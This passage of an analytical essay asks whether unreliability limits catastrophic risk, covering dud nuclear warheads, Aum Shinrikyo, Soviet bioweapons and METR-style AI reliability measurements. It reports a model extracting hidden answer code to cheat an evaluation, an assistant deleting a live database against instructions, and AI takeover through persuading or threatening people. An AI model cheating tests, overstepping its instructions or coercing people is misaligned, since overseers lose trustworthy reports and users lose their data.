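People need a word processor to work nearly every time, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A method that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 60.

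The target of an attack is often an integrated technology too. A hospital needs electricity, water, computers and staff, and may have to close if it loses any of them, so an attacker only has to disable one. This is why the NotPetya malware could cripple a worldwide shipping company.

Something that copies itself can be even less reliable and still spread, because its population tends to grow if each replicator produces more than one working copy on average. If each replicator makes 20 copies and each copy has a 10% chance of working, two work on average, and after ten rounds of copying there are about a thousand. A replicator that makes only one copy eventually dies out, even if that copy has a 99% chance of working.

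Bad luck can still end the process early. If the unreliable replicator starts from one working machine, its line has about an 18% chance of dying out. If it starts from five, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

The same arithmetic helps defenders, because they don't have to find every copy. If they stop more than half of the working copies in each round, each copy is replaced by fewer than one on average, and the spread ends. Health officials rely on this when they isolate patients or vaccinate part of a population.

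In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) looks for the extreme case of this asymmetry by asking whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could kill more than 90% of humanity. He says nobody knows of one yet, but that nothing guarantees a simple defence against a simple weapon. If a recipe for ruin exists, the premise that a catastrophe needs an integrated technology is false. Even if none exists, a weapon that takes a moderate amount of work could still make the premise false.

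### Warheads that would not have exploded

Early nuclear missiles failed often. In 1957, the first two test flights of the Atlas, America's first intercontinental missile, ended in explosions. By the end of 1959, the Air Force had a few Atlas missiles ready for war.

The warheads had problems too. From 1960, American submarines carried the Polaris missile with a warhead called the W47. Shortly before the United States paused nuclear testing in 1958, a safety test had shown that an accident could set off a small nuclear explosion in the W47. Its designers could not run the tests they needed to develop a safer version, so they added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way before the warhead could explode. Corrosion later made the device stick. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, write that "a large fraction"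 of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. Later estimates put the share between 50% and 75%, but the exact figure is uncertain.

A successful test had not revealed the problem. In May 1962 a submarine launched a Polaris missile that flew about 1,900 km and exploded with its full force roughly 2 km from its target. The test showed that the system could work, but not how reliably. Critics also pointed out that technicians had modified that warhead before launch.

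The W47 was an extreme case but not the only one. The W52 warhead entered service in April 1962, after its designers had switched to a safer explosive without a nuclear test. When they later tested it, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield. According to Miller and colleagues, a third of the designs the United States deployed after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to find or fix problems, although experts had thought them all reliable when they entered service.

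The three worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory and were arguing for more nuclear testing, so they had a reason to emphasise the problems. The physicist David Hafemeister wanted a test ban and had the opposite incentive. His paper *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* gives government figures for 164 defects in 46 types of warhead. Most of the defects were minor, with 112 reducing reliability by 1% or less, but nine reduced it by more than 10%, which is enough to matter in a war.

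### How numbers make up for duds

A submarine with 16 Polaris missiles was dangerous even if most of its warheads were duds. If 75% of the warheads would have failed and 80% of the missiles would have flown correctly (the second figure is only illustrative), each missile had a 20% chance of delivering an explosion. On average, about three of the 16 would have worked, and the chance of all 16 failing would have been about 3%. Even the weaker version of the missiles' W47 warhead was about 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

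A single failed part can stop a warhead from exploding, but if one warhead in an arsenal fails, the others can still explode. If each of n warheads works with probability r, the expected number of explosions is n × r, so halving the reliability only doubles the number of warheads needed to keep that expected number the same.

| Share of weapons that work | Weapons needed for 100 expected explosions | Weapons needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
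|---|---|---|
| 90% | 112 | 2 |
| 50% | 200 | 5 |
| 25% | 400 | 11 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |

The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. Many were short-range weapons that could not have reached the Soviet Union. Even if only one in ten warheads had worked, there would have been about 3,100 nuclear explosions.

The figures for at least one explosion hold only if the weapons fail independently, which they don't always do. Miller and colleagues describe seven kinds of warhead in which radioactive ageing had effects the designers did not expect. Two of these gave only half their expected yield in tests. A worse flaw, shared by every warhead of one type, might prevent any of them from exploding, however many the country had built. Having several types reduces this risk, as long as they don't share the faulty part.

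Modern warheads are much more reliable. Hafemeister cites an estimate, based on about 13,000 evaluations, that 1% to 2% would fail because of their non-nuclear parts. The physicist Richard Feynman put the failure rate of mature solid-fuel missiles at about 2%. But these rates are hard to measure precisely. The United States usually tested a warhead type fewer than ten times, and even ten successes in a row would leave roughly a 30% chance that the type's true reliability was below 90%.

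The military also holds warheads to a stricter standard than destroying a target requires. According to Nelson in *If it Ain't Broke*, an American warhead is thought to need a yield within 10% of the intended one. A 100-kiloton warhead that yielded 85 kilotons would fail that standard, although Nelson thinks 15 kilotons would be enough to destroy its target. Planners handle uncertainty by assigning more weapons to a target or choosing more powerful ones.

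Using more weapons compensates less well for unreliability in a surprise attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's missiles. Suppose the enemy has 1,000 missile silos and each attacking warhead has a 90% chance of destroying one. Sending two warheads to each silo would leave about ten intact, and ten surviving missiles could still destroy ten cities. If the chance were 50%, the attacker would need about seven warheads per silo to do slightly better. The sceptic's premise therefore holds for a disarming strike, which needs high reliability because it has to succeed nearly everywhere, but not for the destruction of a country's cities.

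A sceptic can fairly reply that somebody still has to build the arsenal. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb. Nielsen reports that at least two people later worked out plausible designs, but that nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because they could not get the uranium or plutonium. So nuclear weapons still need a large organisation, even if it doesn't have to do everything well.

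### Aum Shinrikyo's many attempts

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best evidence that wanting to cause a catastrophe is not enough to cause one. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, including young people with scientific training, and outsiders estimated its wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leaders had predicted that a nuclear war would destroy most of humanity, and after a humiliating election defeat in 1990 they tried to bring about an apocalypse themselves. According to Nielsen, they worked on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

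The cult tried around ten times to use biological weapons, and nobody is known to have died. Its attacks with the nerve gas sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. Killing that many would require every dose to reach a victim, which the actual death toll shows is unrealistic.

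According to the formula for repeated attempts, ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would have given the cult about an 89% chance of at least one success. Since all its attempts failed, either its chance per attempt was far lower or the attempts failed for the same reasons. A group that doesn't understand why it failed may repeat its mistake, which is the organisational version of a common-cause failure.

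Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, looked for such reasons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares several government programmes with Aum's. She argues that money, equipment and published instructions are not enough, because much of the necessary skill develops in teams that work together for years. Aum's leaders valued loyalty over experience and kept their weapons work secret from most members, including people who might have spotted mistakes. Any illegal programme faces this problem, because the more carefully it hides its work, the harder it is for its staff to learn from each other.

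Aum's failure is more reassuring because it also had advantages that another group might lack. The police did not stop it during five years of attempts, and it could buy equipment through its own companies. But Aum was a single group with an erratic leader. A better-run group might have learned more from the same number of attempts.

### The Soviet biological programme

Cantrill recommends the book *Biohazard* to anyone who thinks a computer program could easily make a new biological weapon. Its author, Ken Alibek, was a senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme before moving to the United States in 1992. He estimated that more than 60,000 people worked on the programme at its peak. The Soviet Union expanded it in the 1970s, around the time the country signed a treaty banning such weapons, and hid much of the work behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

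Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy and political interference made the programme much less productive than its size suggests. Institutes kept information from each other, and scientists had to please officials who did not understand the work. This supports the sceptic, since even a superpower that worked on the problem for decades found it difficult.

The figure of 60,000 is a poor estimate of the minimum, though, because Soviet commanders wanted many different weapons, factories that could produce them in a war, and results they could plan around. Somebody who wants to cause one outbreak needs none of this. The programme's size reflects the demands of a reliable military arsenal, just as the Space Shuttle's software budget reflects the cost of nearly error-free code.

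The programme also killed at least 66 people by accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. According to Alibek, workers had removed a filter and the next shift did not know. A failure of coordination was enough to cause the release. The outbreak ended because anthrax very rarely passes from one person to another, but an outbreak of a disease that spreads easily might have continued.

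### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can store in documents and pass on without meeting. A bread recipe is explicit, while knowing by touch when the dough is ready is tacit. If dangerous technologies depend on tacit knowledge, publishing the instructions does less harm than people might fear.

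The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much engineering it would take. According to The Independent, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

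*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If people stopped designing them and did not train successors, anyone who wanted them later would have to rediscover some of the skills. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) includes institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a country needs to become a nuclear power, along with physicists and uranium or plutonium.

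The weapons laboratories had trouble even copying their own products. Miller and colleagues describe how Livermore rebuilt the W68, a warhead for submarine missiles, after its explosive began to decompose. Some suppliers had gone out of business, so Livermore had to change other materials too. The rebuilt warhead gave a lower yield than expected, and experienced designers could not explain why. Factory workers had always filled gaps in the written specifications with their own knowledge, and nobody had recorded all of it.

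Livermore's scientists warned that designers' judgement could fade within three to five years without nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and its government has continued to certify the stockpile as reliable. Nelson argues that research and better computers gave scientists a better understanding of the weapons than they had during the years of testing. No nuclear test has confirmed that the weapons still work, but the loss of tacit knowledge seems to have done less damage than the laboratory feared, at least for people who only had to maintain designs that already worked.

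An earlier Livermore experiment suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for designing a nuclear weapon than for manufacturing one. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory hired three young physicists in the 1960s because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from public information. The laboratory's experts thought their design would probably work, but the physicists never had to build it.

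### Whether AI can replace experience in the laboratory

An AI system could weaken this protection if it could coach beginners through practical work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five biology tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

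Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the group without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. From these counts, a rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher. AI might have cut the success rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

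Other results are weak evidence of a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and an analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with no benefit.

The trial gives sceptics some support, because AI models that did very well on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks. But nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and the result also depends on how skilled the participants were at using AI. The trial doesn't show whether AI would help trained biologists, who already have much of the tacit knowledge that beginners lack.

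A low success rate isn't always reassuring either. If 50 beginners each had a 6% chance, three would succeed on average. But completing a few practice tasks is very far from making a weapon, and a secret group with 50 recruits would have all the organisational problems that Aum had.

### Ranking the scenarios

We can rank four scenarios by how much coordinated work remains. Nuclear war needs the least, followed by an engineered pandemic, an AI takeover and self-replicating machines. A scenario that needs less work isn't necessarily more likely, because a government can have the means for a catastrophe and never use them.

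Nuclear war needs the least further integration because governments already have about 12,000 warheads, tested missiles and trained crews. A war would need only a decision to start it and a fraction of the weapons to work. Unreliable equipment could even contribute to that decision. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Whether a nuclear war would kill a large part of humanity is disputed, and depends heavily on how badly smoke from burning cities would damage harvests.

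An engineered pandemic needs much less organisation than building an arsenal did, but most of the work is still to be done. The efforts of Aum and the Soviet Union show that this work is difficult and that secrecy makes it harder. Once a disease is spreading, however, infected people pass it on without any further organisation, while defending against it requires laboratories, vaccine factories and clinics in every country. Nobody knows whether a virus could be both contagious and deadly enough to kill most of humanity. Nielsen thinks there is a considerable chance that one could, since known viruses have each of the necessary properties separately. If no such virus is possible, even a perfectly organised group could not cause a pandemic that deadly.

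AI takeover is the hardest to place. Cantrill's joke that AI has no arms or legs has a point, because an AI system would need at least as much integration as Moravec's robot industries to replace people completely. But it might not need to replace them if it could pay, persuade or threaten them into doing the physical work. Companies are already building the data centres and connecting AI to their own systems for commercial reasons, and AI systems can complete some simulated attacks on computer networks. If an AI system could take control through people, it might need little more integration than the economy already provides. Takeover comes third because nobody has shown that an AI system could keep control for long while people were trying to stop it.

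Self-replicating machines need the most integration. A disease uses the machinery of the cells it infects, but a machine that replicated using ordinary matter would have to find its own energy, refine its own materials and make all its own parts, including the parts that make the others. Nanotechnology has stalled far short of that. Engineers might make self-replicators sooner by altering living things. Nielsen discusses "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of reversed molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them publicly stopped because of the danger. Mirror bacteria would rank closer to the engineered pandemic, because biology would supply most of the design.

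Replication can continue despite many bad copies, but only after somebody has built a replicator that can copy itself completely. If it can make every part except one, people have to supply that part and can stop the replication by withholding it.

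## Whether reliability is catching up with capability in AI systems

Both sides now look to AI for evidence, because AI systems change quickly and their failures are easy to see. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), an article from the Washington research institute Brookings, found "not a shred of evidence" that "today's glitchy AI agents" were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It concluded that there was plenty of time to make superintelligence safe.

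That was in July 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents are therefore much more capable than the article assumed, but they still fail at more than half of these tasks. Sceptics can fairly ask whether reliability is improving as fast as capability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The nonprofit METR produces the best-known measurements. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and uses their average time as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent about six times on every task and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

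An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

An AI system with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

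Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at nearly the same pace, about every 207 and 204 days respectively, but that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. If that pace and ratio hold, models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks of a given length about 14 to 18 months after models first succeed at them half the time.

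Both sceptics and their critics can cite this result. AI agents are unreliable at the hardest tasks they can do, and this remains true as they improve. But they become more reliable at any particular task over time, so a failure today is poor evidence that they will fail at the same task in two years.

### Ord's constant rate of failure

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to estimate that horizon in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is its half-life.

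If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the last column assumes that horizons double every seven months.

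| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 4 minutes | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 25 seconds | 5.5 years |

Ord's explanation is that a long task has many steps, and failing any one of them fails the task. The sceptic's argument about the 100-part machine uses the same reasoning. This explanation would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes. But the model doesn't set a limit on reliability. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about two more years at that pace.

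The model worked fairly well for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study. Given the agent's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicted an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and later models

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, less than a third of the predicted 93 minutes. GPT-5, released a few months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon had more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon had grown by two minutes.

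The 80% horizon rose quickly after these two models, which on their own would suggest that capability was improving faster than reliability. Ramez Naam, who is sceptical about such measurements, puts it at four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). That is about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in between.

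The newest measurements are the least certain. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show where its success rate drops. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

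METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Extracting the code took capability, but an employer who wanted the work done would not consider the model reliable.

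In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

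### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis in which every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. The analysis used a curve with an extra parameter, k. The failure rate stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Most AI agents had a k of about 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37.

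For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on very short ones. If k is 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant failure rate. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 15 seconds instead of four minutes. Ord also noted that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and he concluded that nobody really knows these horizons.

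In November 2026, Zhao (2026) challenged the revised view in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, arguing that a falling curve can't show that agents fail less as they work through a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds at about 71% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, a constant failure rate would give it a 6% success rate on eight-hour tasks, but it completes about 25% of them, nearly all of them easier ones. The average failure rate seems to fall even though the rate within each task is constant.

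Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. This still holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If agents fail less often as a task goes on, two successes should be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if they fail more often, that task should be less than twice as long.

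In METR's data, a typical leading model was as likely to succeed at both of two equally long tasks as at one task only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if small errors piled up. The evidence was clearest for the five leading models in METR's original set of tasks. In the larger set, it disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

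The paper has a single author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports checking the results personally. Zhao also acknowledges another possible explanation, that a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI agent even if its errors don't accumulate. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until then, neither sceptics nor their critics can use METR's curve to show whether errors accumulate or agents recover from them.

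### What the Princeton group found

A time horizon still describes reliability only as a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers whose broader definition appeared at the start, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. They used 165 general assistant tasks, which involved searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and giving refunds.

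The researchers ran every task five times to measure consistency. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately made tools fail. To measure predictability, they asked each agent after it finished how confident it was, then compared that confidence with the actual result.

Accuracy improved a lot over the two years, but reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another run, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request.

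The newest models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and most of their violations were not severe. Their confidence also matched their average success rate better. But on the general tasks, their confidence was not a noticeably better guide to which particular answers were wrong, which users need to know when deciding what to check.

A flat consistency score doesn't prove that reliability has stopped improving, because the score can fall as an agent gets better. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time drops from 1 to 0, and at 90% it still scores only 0.64. A model that is learning to do hard tasks may therefore look less consistent for a while, although most users would prefer it to the old one.

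Bad tests can also make agents look unreliable. The Princeton group used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Agents did considerably better on the corrected set. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they tried only one software setup for each set of tasks, and another might give quite different results.

The remaining unreliability matters less when someone checks the work. AI coding tools have become popular despite their mistakes because a programmer can review the code before using it. When nobody does, the same mistakes can do serious damage. The paper mentions an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to.

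### A million steps without an error

Checking can also be automatic. The Brookings article cited research from Apple in which AI models failed completely at difficult versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. A model that made one mistake in every 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

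A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a solution to the 20-disk puzzle with no mistakes. Its system, MAKER, treated every move as a separate task and queried a language model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of the others. Most moves needed only a few rounds of voting, though some took many more.

This voting rule greatly reduces errors if the answers are independent. Suppose each answer is right 99.9% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. A wrong move then wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. If each answer is right only 99% of the time, that chance rises to about 66%. The components have to be fairly reliable to start with, as von Neumann found.

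The mistakes in MAKER were independent enough for this to work, whereas coding agents shared many mistakes in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. The puzzle helped because a simple rule gives the right move at every point, the model needs to know very little about earlier moves, and a computer can easily tell whether two answers are the same. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of systems made of many agents, likewise attributes the result to splitting the task into single steps and cross-checking each one. Its theory doesn't cover agents that debate in ordinary language, because they can be persuasive even when they are wrong.

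METR would probably not count the puzzle as a very long task, because it regards a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair reveals a new problem and nobody can list the steps in advance. Cantrill's engineers could not have found their faulty voltage regulator by voting, because nobody had yet thought of the right answer.

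The experiment nevertheless shows that an unreliable model can complete a task that takes a million correct steps if somebody finds a way to divide the work into steps that are easy to check. This refutes a simple version of the sceptic's argument, that unreliability alone rules out such tasks. Nobody knows how much of the work in a dangerous project could be divided like this, though factories and armies have long organised people in much the same way.

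### Benchmark scores and real work

In 2026, AI systems performed much better on tests than in ordinary work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that AI systems have to explore without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which doesn't include OpenAI's own aids for managing information. Either score is an enormous gain in six months, but the 37-point difference suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it.

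OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, AI agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

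Under Ord's constant-rate model, both increases mean the failure rate per hour of work nearly halved in seven months. That is about as fast as the progress Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025, but slower than the doubling every four months that Newsroom America reports for METR's chart. So reliability in real work seems to be improving quickly, though perhaps not as quickly as scores on METR's tasks.

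Naam, a writer on technology, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times higher. His OpenAI figure, which allows for vague or impossible requests, is well below the roughly 50 minutes that Ord's model would predict from a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks. This supports Ord's later view that agents are worse at short tasks than a constant failure rate suggests.

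Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it pays don't know the project, so they take longer than an employee who does, up to ten times as long by an estimate Naam cites. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But neither point makes the agents more reliable for current users.

Other critics doubt that METR's figures mean much. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was small and biased. *The latest AI scaling graph*, from the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objects to using human working time as a measure of difficulty. The objection is reasonable, since tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines and vice versa, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner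 than real jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons there differ widely, so the trend is better supported than any single time-horizon estimate.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, which people were still using mainly as an assistant.

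In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Naam points instead to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

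Outsiders can't easily judge between them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the scores, which come from tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. But if METR is even roughly right, AI systems can speed up research a good deal while still unreliable, as long as people catch their mistakes. The Brookings article had treated glitches as a sign that such help was far away.

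### Repeated attempts at a simulated attack

An attacker may not need anyone to catch an AI model's mistakes, because it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In one set of tests in 2026, an AI model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In a later set, the figure was 6 of 10.

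If all the steps were equally hard and any mistake ended the run, the model would have to get each step right about 96.3% of the time to succeed in 30% of runs, and about 98.4% of the time to succeed in 60%. A small improvement at each step can therefore double the number of complete attacks.

Repeated attempts make even more difference. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five independent runs have about an 83% chance of at least one success. If each run has a 60% chance, two runs give about the same overall chance, and five give about 99%.

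Twenty runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the model's true success rate had not changed, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 18% of the time.

Success on one network is also weak evidence that a model will succeed on another. The runs were all on the same simulation, and METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that a model fails some tasks every time. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on one of METR's tasks had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If a model can never break into a particular network, repeated attempts won't help an attacker, though trying many different networks may help a lot.

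Outside a simulation, a failed attack can also make later ones less likely to succeed, because a company's security staff may notice it and close the gap before the next attempt.
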